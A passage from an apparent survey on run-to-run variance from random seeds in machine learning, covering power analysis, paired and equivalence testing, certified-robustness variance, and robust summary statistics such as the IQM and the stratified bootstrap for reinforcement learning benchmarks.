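where k is the number of runs, V is the variance of a single score, and ρ is the average correlation between runs that comes from whatever they share. If ρ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate. If ρ is 0.5, it never falls below V/2, so even 1,000 runs are no better than two fully independent ones. Varying more sources lowers ρ.

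In an ideal experiment, every run would have its own data split and its own hyperparameter search. This is very expensive: 100 such runs took 1,070 hours. Searching once and reusing the result for all 100 runs took 21 hours, about a fifty-first of the time. The accuracy of this cheaper method depended on what else the researchers varied:

- With new initial weights only, 100 runs were at best about as informative as two ideal runs.
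- With new data splits only, they were worth two to ten ideal runs.
- With everything new except the hyperparameters, they were worth between two and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task.

Varying only the initial weights was the usual practice at the time. Varying the other sources of randomness too requires no extra training, but it conflicts with most benchmarks, which have one official test set so that every method is tested on the same examples. Bouthillier and colleagues reply that a benchmark should measure how methods perform on the wider population of examples, and that a fixed test set is only one sample from it. A researcher can keep the comparison fair by training both methods on the same random splits and comparing them split by split.

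To compare two methods, they propose estimating how often method A beats method B across such pairs of runs. They would call A better only if a confidence interval for this share lies entirely above 50% and extends above 75%. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a 75% win rate means that A's average score is about 0.95 standard deviations higher. Detecting a difference of that size takes 29 pairs of runs, with a 5% risk of a false positive and a 5% risk of missing it.

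In simulations based on the five tasks, the usual practice of comparing one run of each method gave a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. The proposed test reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a lead of two standard deviations, the size of a typical published improvement, missed about 90% of meaningful improvements because the threshold was fixed. A t-test avoids this problem.

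Varying one source at a time can't show how sources interact. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) deals with this through variance component analysis, which varies several things together and estimates how much each contributes. In one example, it breaks down the score on a single test sentence:

score = overall mean + effect of the sentence + effect of the training settings + remainder

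The remainder includes interactions, such as a setting that helps only with certain sentences. The method then calculates a reliability coefficient, φ = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σ_Δ²), where σₛ² is the variance between sentences and σ_Δ² is the variance from everything else. If these were 6 and 2, φ would be 0.75. A value near 1 means scores differ mainly because some sentences are harder than others, so training with different settings would give similar results.

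### Runs that fail completely

The accuracy of some supervised networks varies by far more than a few tenths of a point. Pham and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small network for recognising digits, 16 times on MNIST without fixing any seeds. The best run reached 99.0% accuracy. Four runs ended at 8.6%, 9.9%, 10.6% and 19.7%, little or no better than guessing among ten digits. The standard deviation was 38.7 points, which suggests that the other 12 runs all came close to 99%. In that case the mean would be about 77%, which no run scored.

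Pham and colleagues attribute the failures to unlucky initial weights. When they fixed the seeds, repeated runs of LeNet5 differed by at most 1.2 points. Fixed-seed runs of LeNet1, the very small network, stayed within 0.1 points of each other, but runs without fixed seeds ranged from 87.8% to 98.6%. Fixing the seed can therefore hide this kind of instability. A few extra runs may also miss it, as with the rare DQN failures on the navigation task.

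*Measuring deep learning performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) examines how common unusually bad runs are, using 186 experiments with 100 seeds each (18,600 runs) on image classifiers and time-series forecasting networks. The forecasting networks had nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as the image classifiers. Image classifiers with higher average scores did not give more consistent results, so a good average does not ensure that bad runs are rare. Larger image classifiers had fewer outliers but no less spread overall.

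The scores often departed from a normal distribution, particularly in forecasting, but a normal distribution fitted well in the five tasks of the 2021 study by Bouthillier and colleagues. Intervals and tests that assume normality are therefore safer for some tasks than for others, and finding out which takes many runs.

### Similar accuracy, very different robustness

Networks with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in certified robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, studied whether small changes to an image can change a network's answer. They used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change of up to ε in any pixel would change the answer. Certified robustness is the share of test images for which the verifier finds a proof.

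In one study, researchers trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds, stopped training each one when its accuracy reached 99.4%, and ran a robustness verifier on 100 images per network. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At ε = 0.007, certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second task, recognising frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation of certified robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on ε.

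The MNIST figure of 28.9 points is so large partly because it was measured at ε = 0.007, where robustness drops steeply. Average robustness fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, so a network that tolerates slightly larger changes scores much higher at 0.007. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the networks differed by only 10% to 15% in the size of change they could typically withstand, which is still a real difference but less dramatic than the 28.9 points suggest.

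Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers that proposed ways to improve certified robustness. The largest gains in these papers ranged from about 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that the gains are unconvincing. The lack of intervals is a fair criticism, but comparing the gains with the seed variation among their own ten networks is weaker evidence. They trained those networks in the ordinary way, whereas many of the papers used methods designed to make networks easier to certify, and the results of those methods may vary less across seeds.

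### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that in standard image classification, networks that score higher because of a lucky seed are hardly any better on new images, which is an important objection to worrying about seeds.

Jordan trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, with 64 passes through the data per run. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If lucky seeds produced better networks, the networks that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. If the scores followed a bell curve, the top quarter of networks on the first half would have beaten the average there by roughly 0.27 points. On the second half, they beat it by only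 0.02 points. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

This happens because the networks make their mistakes almost independently. Each test image behaves like a coin with its own bias. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one difficult image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If success on one had no bearing on success on the other, 36.2% × 60.7%, or 21.97%, of the networks should have got both right. The actual share was 21.83%. If all the images behave like this, the variance of accuracy across runs is

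(1/n²) × Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

where n is the number of test images and eᵢ is the share of networks that get image i wrong. For CIFAR-10, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost the whole of the observed 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated how much the networks would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images, and got a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. The estimate for ImageNet, from 1,000 networks, was 0.034 points.

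Most of the variation in these test scores is therefore test-item noise, the uncertainty from testing on a finite set of images. With more images, lucky and unlucky answers would largely cancel out.

Jordan also derived a way to predict this noise without training many networks. Suppose that the task has two classes, and that a share q of the networks puts a certain group of images in class 1. Trained networks are often well calibrated as a group, which means that about a share q of those images really do belong to class 1. The networks that choose class 2 are wrong about those images, and the networks that choose class 1 are wrong about the rest. The average error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, or 2q(1 − q). The variance of a single image's result across runs is q(1 − q), exactly half of that. Averaged over n images, this gives

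variance of test accuracy ≈ error rate / 2n

A two-class network with a 5% error rate and 10,000 test images should then have a standard deviation of about 0.16 points across seeds. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes, and its predictions were very close (R² = 0.996).

### What this means for choosing a model and comparing methods

Jordan's result matters most to people who need one good network to use. If training is standard and new images will resemble the old ones, they can train once and keep that network. Training 20 networks and picking the best would improve the test score but not performance on new images.

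In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment, optimizing the seed would mostly have picked networks that happened to suit the validation images. This conflicts with Picard's earlier conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, and with the recommendation in *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) to optimize the seed like any other hyperparameter. Bethard did note that the seed's effect depends on the network and the data.

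But the result doesn't justify claims that one method beats another by a small margin, because those claims rest on test scores, which vary across seeds whatever the reason. With Jordan's standard deviation of 0.149 points, the gap between single runs of two equally good methods would have a standard deviation of 0.21 points and would exceed 0.41 points about one time in 20. A paper that reports a gain of 0.3 points from one run of each method has not shown that its method is better, even if every run of that method would have produced an equally good network.

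Averaging over seeds reduces this problem. With 20 runs per method, the standard deviation of the gap falls to about 0.05 points. But the averages still describe performance on one set of test images, and another set might favour the other method. A larger test set or the resampling that Bouthillier and colleagues recommend would help with both problems.

### Where seeds make a lasting difference

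Jordan found several cases in which some seeds produced better networks than others. After only four passes through the training data, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, and nearly all of it (0.52) reflected real differences in quality. Fine-tuning the language model BERT-large was another case. Differences between networks were also larger when the test images were unlike the training images. The ImageNet networks had an estimated standard deviation of 0.257 points on sketches of objects, over seven times as much as on ordinary photographs.

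The spread of test scores alone isn't enough to tell which kind of variation is present. When Jordan raised the CIFAR-10 learning rate from 0.5 to 1.0, the standard deviation of test scores rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in real quality grew fivefold.

Certified robustness is a clearer exception. Le and Cao repeated Jordan's test by splitting their 100 images into two halves. For the MNIST networks, the correlation between robustness on the two halves was between 0.966 and 0.989, so some seeds did produce more robust networks. Using more test images would not remove this variation, so a researcher comparing two training methods would have to train each of them many times.

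Le and Cao advise against picking the most robust of several networks, arguing that this treats the seed as something to tune. That is a good reason not to use the best network as evidence for a training method. It is less convincing for someone who wants a robust digit classifier, because a verifier's proof applies to the particular network, and the MNIST results suggest that the best network would stay ahead on new images.

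Their second reason is that luck may not carry over to other data. For the Mars networks, the correlation between the two halves ranged from 0.311 to 0.834, depending on ε. These figures are very uncertain because there were only ten networks. A 95% confidence interval for the lowest runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the experiment can't show whether the lucky Mars networks were really more robust.

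## How many seeds a comparison needs

The number of runs a comparison needs depends mainly on how large the difference between the methods is relative to the spread across seeds. Henderson and colleagues therefore suggested using a power analysis to work out the number of runs before the main experiment, instead of recommending a fixed number.

A comparison of two methods can produce a false positive, which is a claim that they differ when their true averages are equal, or a false negative, which is a failure to detect a real difference. Researchers set the false positive rate by choosing the p-value threshold for significance, usually 0.05. Statistical power is 100% minus the false negative rate, so the usual target of 80% means missing one real difference in five. With a fixed number of runs, a stricter p-value threshold makes false negatives more common, so reducing both errors requires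 more runs or less variation between them.

### Deriving the number of runs

Suppose two methods have the same variance V across seeds (the square of the standard deviation) and researchers train each method n times. The gap between their averages then has a standard error of √(2V/n). If the methods are equally good, the gap follows a bell curve centred on zero, with 5% of the curve more than 1.96 standard errors from the centre. A gap of more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction is therefore significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

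If the true difference is d, the bell curve is centred on d instead. For 80% of it to lie beyond the threshold, d must exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2V/n)

Solving for n gives the general formula, where the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84 in this case:

n = 2 × (z for the error level + z for the power)² × V / d²

With these values, n is about 15.7 × V/d², so halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per method, half a standard deviation about 63, and a quarter about 252.

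For the earlier reinforcement learning example, with a standard deviation of 791 points, detecting a difference of 500 points would take 40 runs per method. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment the standard deviation was 0.149 percentage points, so detecting a gain of 0.1 points would take 35 runs per method, and detecting a gain of 0.3 points would take only about four.

The formula assumes the spread is known, but in practice researchers estimate it from the same runs, so the t-test uses a multiplier larger than 1.96. The required number of runs rises only from 16 to 17 and from 63 to 64, but for a difference of two standard deviations it rises from four to six.

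These numbers are high for reinforcement learning. Patterson and colleagues describe experiments that test agents on dozens of tasks, each with the equivalent of 30 days of experience, and note that this scale often conflicts with the need for statistical evidence. Every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Too few runs also distort the differences that reach significance. With five runs per method and an accurate estimate of the spread, a difference must be about 1.46 standard deviations to reach significance in a t-test. If the true difference is one standard deviation, most significant results will exaggerate it.

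### A worked comparison on HalfCheetah

In 2018, Colas and colleagues worked through a power analysis using two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah. One explores by adding noise to the agent's actions, and the other by adding noise to its network's weights.

They started with a pilot study of five runs per variant. Action noise averaged 3,523 points with a standard deviation of 1,341, and weight noise averaged 4,905 with a standard deviation of 990. For Welch's t-test, the t statistic is

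t = (x₁ − x₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where x is each variant's average, s its standard deviation and n its number of runs. Ignoring the sign, this gives 1,382/745, or 1.85, and a p-value of about 0.1. The difference was not significant despite a gap of 39%.

They also used a bootstrap test, under which a difference is significant if its 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero. The same ten runs did show a significant difference by this test.

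Next they calculated that Welch's test would miss a true gap of 1,382 points 51% of the time with five runs per variant and 19% of the time with ten, so they chose ten. The new averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and both tests found a significant difference. They report p = 0.0037 for Welch's test, but the averages and standard deviations they print imply about 0.011 for a two-sided test, which is also significant.

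Ten runs was optimistic because the calculation used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and so has a lower threshold. A two-sided test with ten runs would miss the gap about 30% of the time. The formula above, with the average of the two variances as V, gives 12 runs.

The calculation also treated the pilot's gap as the true gap, although its standard error was 745 points. If the real gap were half as large, the formula would give 46 runs. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

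### Why small pilots mislead

A pilot also has to supply the standard deviation, which five runs estimate poorly. Colas and colleagues simulated runs with a true standard deviation of 1. Estimates from five runs were too low by 0.06 on average, but an estimate of 0.6 was not unusual. For a difference of 0.9, someone using that low estimate would plan seven runs per method instead of the 17 calculated from the true value. Seven runs would detect the difference less than half the time.

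They recommend at least 20 runs per method in the pilot, and then more runs than the calculation gives. This advice is statistically sound but awkward to follow, because 20 runs per method are already enough to detect a difference of one standard deviation. It is most useful when the differences of interest are small or when several later comparisons can reuse the pilot's estimate.

If researchers test the pilot runs, double the number of runs when the result is not significant, and test again, the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 8%, because either test can produce a false positive. Adding runs in stages needs a test designed for it, such as the adaptive one that *AdaStop* (2023) proposes for deep reinforcement learning agents.

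Comparing many methods raises the chance of a false positive. At a significance threshold of 0.05, ten independent comparisons between equally good methods have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Colas and colleagues advise dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which is called the Bonferroni correction. For ten comparisons the threshold becomes 0.005, and detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 27 runs per method instead of 16.

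### Which test to use with few runs

In the 2018 study, the bootstrap test gave more false positives than Welch's test with five runs per group. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) extended the comparison to six tests in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They drew artificial scores from a bell curve, a skewed distribution and a distribution with two peaks, and trained two algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on HalfCheetah. They then drew small samples from these scores thousands of times and counted how often each test was wrong.

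The bootstrap test produced far too many false positives with fewer than about 40 runs per method, and the recommended minimum is 50. With few runs, it appears more powerful than Welch's test only because differences reach significance too easily. The permutation test, which shuffles the runs between the two methods to see how large a gap chance produces, was unreliable with fewer than ten runs per method.

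When scores don't follow a bell curve, textbooks often recommend rank-based tests such as the Mann-Whitney test, which use only the order of the scores. These tests worked well when both methods had the same skewed distribution. With 20 runs per method and a difference of half a standard deviation, the Mann-Whitney test had 63% power and Welch's t-test had 40%. But when only one method's scores were skewed, the rank-based tests gave many false positives, and more runs made this worse. A researcher with a handful of runs can't tell whether both methods' scores are skewed in the same way or only one method's are.

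Welch's test was the most reliable, although its false positive rate could reach about 10% with skewed scores. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend using it with a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.01, when the distribution of scores is uncertain. The table shows its power at the usual 0.05 threshold with normally distributed scores.

| Runs per method | Difference of 0.5 standard deviations | 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations |
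|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | not given |

For a difference of half a standard deviation, power was 69% with 50 runs and 94% with 100, which is consistent with the formula's estimate of 63 runs for 80% power. The paper recommends about 100 runs, more than the formula gives, partly because it simulated no run counts between 50 and 100.

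On HalfCheetah, SAC's average was 0.93 standard deviations above TD3's. Colas and colleagues estimated that 10 to 15 runs of each algorithm would detect this difference with 80% power. That estimate looks low, since the sample-size formula gives 19 and their own simulations with normally distributed results also suggest nearly 20.

### Sharing seeds between methods

Researchers can sometimes manage with fewer runs by pairing them. They train both methods under the same conditions, subtract one score from the other, and repeat. Anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out. If both methods have variance V and the correlation between paired scores is ρ, then

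variance of the difference = 2V(1 − ρ)

and the required number of runs shrinks by the same factor, 1 − ρ. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 pairs if ρ is 0 and eight if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is −0.3, it takes 21. Pairing uncorrelated runs also costs a little power, because five pairs give a less certain estimate of the spread than two separate groups of five.

The saving therefore depends on whether the paired runs share anything that affects the score. Giving both runs the same seed often helps little. If two methods use networks of different shapes, or draw random numbers in a different order, the same seed produces different random choices in each. Even with identical starting weights, the two runs soon diverge, as in Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment.

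Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, measured these correlations using ten seeds. For small CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), the correlation between same-seed accuracies was −0.23. In a second comparison, between two activation functions (the formulas that determine each unit's output), it was −0.44. With only ten pairs, neither correlation differs clearly from zero, but there was no sign of a benefit from pairing runs by seed.

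The seed can matter more when it determines something substantial, such as the pretrained model. Knopov and Shvai also analysed 25 versions of the language model BERT, each pretrained from a different seed and then fine-tuned for a sentiment task at two learning rates. Scores at the two learning rates had a correlation of 0.48 across the versions, so comparing them within each version would cut the required number of runs almost in half.

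### A protocol that three seeds can never pass

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposed a paired procedure for laboratories that can do only a few runs. A researcher trains both methods with each of three seeds and records the three differences. The researcher can claim an improvement only if a bootstrap interval lies entirely above zero and a sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05. The sign-flip test assumes that, if the methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive. It flips the signs at random and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

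Du tried this protocol on two image datasets and a collection of news articles, with changes to training that might add about one or two points of accuracy. On the news articles, one change raised accuracy by an average of 1.03 points, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.20. An unpaired Welch's test gave p = 0.003, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.24. The protocol found no significant improvement in any experiment, which Du presents as a useful safeguard against overclaiming.

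With three seeds, though, no other outcome was possible. Three differences have only eight combinations of signs, and two of them (the original and its exact reverse) always give an average as far from zero as the observed one. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2/8, or 0.25, apart from small errors from random sampling, so even a gain of 50 points would fail. Du expects the protocol to detect moderate improvements with five or more seeds, but five seeds give a minimum p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, so at least six are necessary.

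The other half of the rule is too lenient. A bootstrap interval from three differences can't extend beyond the smallest and largest of them. If the methods are equally good, all three differences will still have the same sign about a quarter of the time, and the interval will then exclude zero.

Du also compared identical methods to check for false positives. Every difference was exactly zero, as expected when the same program runs twice with the same seed, so this check could not measure how often chance produces a false improvement. The experiments do show that a single run can exaggerate a gain. In one comparison on images with noisy labels, a single run suggested a gain of 1.88 points, while the three-seed average was 1.02 and the interval ran from −1.26 to 2.25.

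### Sharing data splits

Pairing is more useful when researchers vary the split between training and test data, as Bouthillier and colleagues recommend. Some test sets are harder than others, and a hard one lowers both methods' scores. For example, suppose the choice of test set contributes a standard deviation of 0.95 points and the seed contributes 0.3. Detecting a difference of 0.5 points with separate splits for each method would take 63 runs per method. If both methods used the same splits and found the same examples equally hard, six pairs would be enough. Real methods agree less closely on which examples are hard, so the reduction is smaller. Pairing has no such benefit with one fixed test set, because its difficulty is the same in every run.

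The example also assumes fresh data for every split. In practice, researchers usually split one dataset repeatedly (cross-validation). Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, studied how much this helps. As in Bouthillier and colleagues' analysis, new splits reduce the error that comes from the split, which retraining on a fixed split does not.

In one study, researchers trained image classifiers to recognise cancer in tissue scans, using small samples from a large collection, and estimated the true accuracies from about 245,000 other images. With 240 images for training and validation, the network MobileNetV2 was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than DenseNet121. A single split ranked the two networks correctly in 46% of 50 repetitions, and averaging results over 20 splits shared by both networks ranked them correctly in 82%.

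Proving the difference from one small dataset was much harder. The 20 splits reuse the same images, so an ordinary paired t-test would treat them as more independent than they are. A standard correction replaces 1/K in the variance of the average, where K is the number of splits, with

1/K + (size of test set / size of training set)

The second term was 0.25 in these experiments, so in the corrected test, any number of splits counts as no more than four independent pairs. MobileNetV2 was 4.0 points better than WideResNet101_2 when both had 640 images. Using 20 splits ranked the two networks correctly in every repetition, but the test found a significant difference in only 26% of repetitions. In nine of the 14 comparisons with a real difference, the test never found a significant one with 20 splits. Repeated splitting is therefore a good way to estimate which method is better, but it can't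 replace a larger dataset when the aim is to show that the difference is significant.

### Showing that two methods perform equally

Finding no significant difference between two methods after training each two or three times doesn't show that they perform equally. With three runs per method, Welch's test misses a true difference of one standard deviation 88% of the time, so a non-significant result is likely even if the methods differ by that much. Researchers often make this mistake when they want to show that there is no important difference, for instance that a method needing less compute works as well as one needing more.

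Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the methods differ by at least some margin, and checks whether the data contradict it. The researchers choose the margin beforehand as the smallest difference that would matter to them. The usual procedure, which comes from trials of generic drugs, consists of two one-sided tests, one for whether method A could be worse than B by at least the margin and one for whether it could be better by at least the margin. If both tests reject these possibilities at the 5% level, the researchers can call the methods equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

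A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. In one language-task comparison, Knopov and Shvai found a difference of 0.40 points of accuracy between two learning rates, with a 90% interval of 0.28 to 0.52. The interval excludes zero, but the two settings are equivalent if the chosen margin is one point.

The main example compares two ways to train a classifier that also detects unfamiliar images. The score was the probability that the model rates an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one. Two runs of each method gave averages of 0.702 and 0.708. The difference was within the 0.01 margin for a tie, but its 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, so the runs had not ruled out differences several times larger than the margin.

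The experiment had almost no chance of showing equivalence. In simulations with the same spread, two runs per method established it only about 3% of the time, even when the methods were exactly equal. The number of runs for 80% power comes from a formula much like the earlier one:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × V / margin²

The 1.645 is the 5% threshold for a one-sided test. The 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failure on each side, because the estimated difference can be too high or too low. With a standard deviation of 0.0080, each method needs 11 runs, or 12 after correcting for the fact that the spread is estimated. Showing equivalence within a margin thus takes about as many runs as detecting a difference of that size.

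Twelve runs per method are enough only if the methods are exactly equal. If the true difference were 0.0056, as in the four runs, 12 runs per method would give only 36% power, and reaching 80% would take about 42. Halving the margin to 0.005 would require 45 runs per method even if the methods were equal. All these figures use a spread estimated from just two runs per method, so the required number could be anywhere from four to several hundred or more.

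Knopov and Shvai tested the formula on a public collection of 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in their seeds. They repeatedly drew two groups at random, so that the true difference was zero, and chose a margin for which the formula gives 12 runs. The test established equivalence in 79% of draws, close to the predicted 83%.

Estimating the spread from a pilot of five runs per group gave worse results. Two-thirds of the pilots led to experiments that were too small, and the success rate fell to 66%, or 60% with a tighter margin. This was partly because a few seeds in the collection gave much worse networks. Ten pilot runs have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5%, and without them the spread looks too small.

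Replacing the pilot's variance with the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for it largely solved this. The success rates rose to 80% and 78%, but the experiments required about one and a half times as many runs. The same precaution should help with ordinary tests for a difference, since underestimating the spread also makes those experiments too small.

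## Reporting a few runs on many tasks

Reinforcement learning researchers often test a method on a suite of tasks, so each additional run means training on every task again. Five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time under the standard protocol of 200 million frames per game. A power calculation might show that 20 runs per method are needed, which would take over 4,000 days.

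Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ask what researchers can learn from the three to ten runs per task that they usually have the compute for. They recommend reporting an interval around every summary score and choosing summary scores that vary less from one set of runs to the next. Agarwal and Castro (2021), in *RLiable*, introduce a free software library that does the calculations.

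Games have different scoring scales, so researchers first normalize the scores:

normalized score = (agent's score − score of random play) / (average human score − score of random play)

Random play scores 0 on this scale, and an average human scores 1.

### A hundred runs of five Atari algorithms

Agarwal and colleagues studied Atari 100k, a benchmark that requires less compute, in which an agent learns each of 26 games from two to three hours of play. Most published results on it came from three or five runs. The team trained each of five published algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on every game. Including a second version of DrQ and extra runs of DER, they completed 18,200 training runs, which took 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time.

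They then randomly drew small sets of runs from each algorithm's 100, as if many laboratories had each repeated the experiment with only a few runs. For each set they calculated the usual summary, the median across games of each game's average score. Researchers preferred the median because one game with an enormous score can dominate a mean.

The median varied widely from one small set of runs to another. It was also biased, so medians from small sets were wrong even on average. Suppose three games have true scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, which makes the true median 0.3. In half of all experiments, chance lowers the middle game's average score to 0.1, so the game at 0.2 becomes the median. In the other half, chance raises the middle game's average to 0.5, and the median is 0.5. The average of these medians is 0.35. For SPR, the expected median changed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, which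 is more than a third of SPR's average lead over one version of DrQ.

To find out how many runs would be enough, Agarwal and colleagues compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. With the median, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. Even with no improvement, two sets of 100 runs could differ by 20%. They concluded that the median needs 50 to 100 runs on this benchmark, which few research projects can manage.

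Some published rankings also reversed. OTR had scored higher than DER, but the 100 runs suggest that DER may be better. Seeds may not fully explain this reversal, because Agarwal and colleagues had to write their own versions of both algorithms and changed one of DER's settings.

The reversal of CURL and DER has a clearer cause, a difference in scoring. CURL's published score was the best of ten tests during training, while DER's came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published results. Scoring both at the end of training also gave strong evidence in DER's favour. Another method, SUNRISE, had used the best of eight settings for each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this for DER with a setting that had no effect, and the gain explained much of SUNRISE's apparent lead.

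### Summarizing scores across tasks

The recommended summaries are easiest to compare on a small example. Suppose that two methods have four runs on each of two tasks, with these normalized scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 5.0 |
| Method B | 0.1, 0.3, 0.35, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 |

The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the runs from all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Method A has eight scores, so the two lowest (0.2 and 0.3) and the two highest (1.2 and 5.0) drop out. The IQM is

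(0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.575

For method B, the same calculation gives (0.35 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4, or about 0.638. The ordinary mean reverses the ranking, with 1.125 for A and 0.631 for B, because one of A's runs scored 5.0. If that run had scored 50, A's mean would be 6.75 and its IQM would still be 0.575. Two Atari algorithms did score over 50 times the human level on the game James Bond, which adds about 0.9 to a mean over 55 games.

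The IQM is also steadier than the median because it averages the middle half of the scores. SPR's expected median on Atari 100k differed by 0.05 between three runs and 100 runs, while its expected IQM differed by only 0.006.

But the IQM excludes failures as well as lucky runs. If method A's two worst runs had scored zero, its IQM would not change. Patterson and colleagues warn about this for single tasks. In their experiments, DQN failed badly in a small share of runs in nearly every environment, and some agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. Dropping those runs hides a weakness of the algorithm. They consider the IQM more useful across a suite, where some games are trivial and others nearly impossible, but even there it can leave out the hardest and easiest tasks.

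The optimality gap measures how far runs fall short of a target γ, usually 1:

optimality gap = average over all runs of max(0, γ − score)

Method A's shortfalls are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on the first task and 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0 on the second, so its gap is 3.2/8, or 0.40. Method B's gap is 0.38, which is slightly better. This measure includes bad runs, but exceeding the target doesn't improve it. It suits people who want human-level performance on every game, and the result depends on the target they choose.

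The probability of improvement compares every run of one method with every run of the other on the same task:

P(A > B) = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of pairs

Method A wins 8 of the 16 pairs on the first task and ties one, which gives 53%. It wins 9 of 16 on the second, or 56%. The average over the two tasks is 55%. This measure ignores the size of each win, so a win of 5.0 against 1.1 counts the same as one of 1.2 against 1.1.

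A score distribution, also called a performance profile, keeps more of the information. It is a curve showing the share of runs that score above each threshold τ:

F(τ) = (number of runs scoring above τ) / (M × N)

where M is the number of tasks and N is the number of runs per task. At a threshold of 0.5, the curve is at 50% for A and 62.5% for B. At a threshold of 1, it is at 25% for A and 12.5% for B. The curves cross, which means that B more often reaches a moderate score and A more often reaches a high one. A single run can move the curve by at most 1/(M × N), however extreme its score. But the curve doesn't show which tasks the scores come from, so two methods that excel at different games can have the same curve.

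| Summary | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.125 | 0.631 | A |
| IQM | 0.575 | 0.638 | B |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.38 | B |
| Chance of beating the other method | 55% | 45% | A |

Rankings of real algorithms on the full Atari benchmark also depended on which summary statistic was used. Agarwal and colleagues consider it an open question which statistic is best. Patterson and colleagues warn researchers against trying several and reporting the one that favours their method. Choosing the statistic before running the experiment prevents this practice.

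### Intervals from all the tasks together

Each of these summaries still needs a confidence interval, for which Agarwal and colleagues recommend the stratified bootstrap. Unlike the ordinary bootstrap, it resamples the runs separately within each task, so every resample has N runs for each of the M tasks, and the summary score is computed from all M × N runs. They used 50,000 resamples.

For method A, one resample might contain 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on the first task and 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2 on the second. Its IQM is 0.525.

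Three runs on each of 26 games give the calculation 78 scores, so unusual results on individual games partly cancel out. Agarwal and colleagues checked the coverage of these intervals on Atari 100k, treating 200 runs of DER as the ground truth. The intervals for the median and the IQM were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

With N runs per task, the bootstrap estimates the standard error of each task's average at about √((N − 1)/N) of its true value, and adding more tasks doesn't correct this. For a mean over many similar tasks, a nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true mean about 89% of the time with three runs per task, 92% with five and 94% with ten. Researchers still use the method with very few runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports stratified bootstrap intervals from three runs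 per Atari game, so its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

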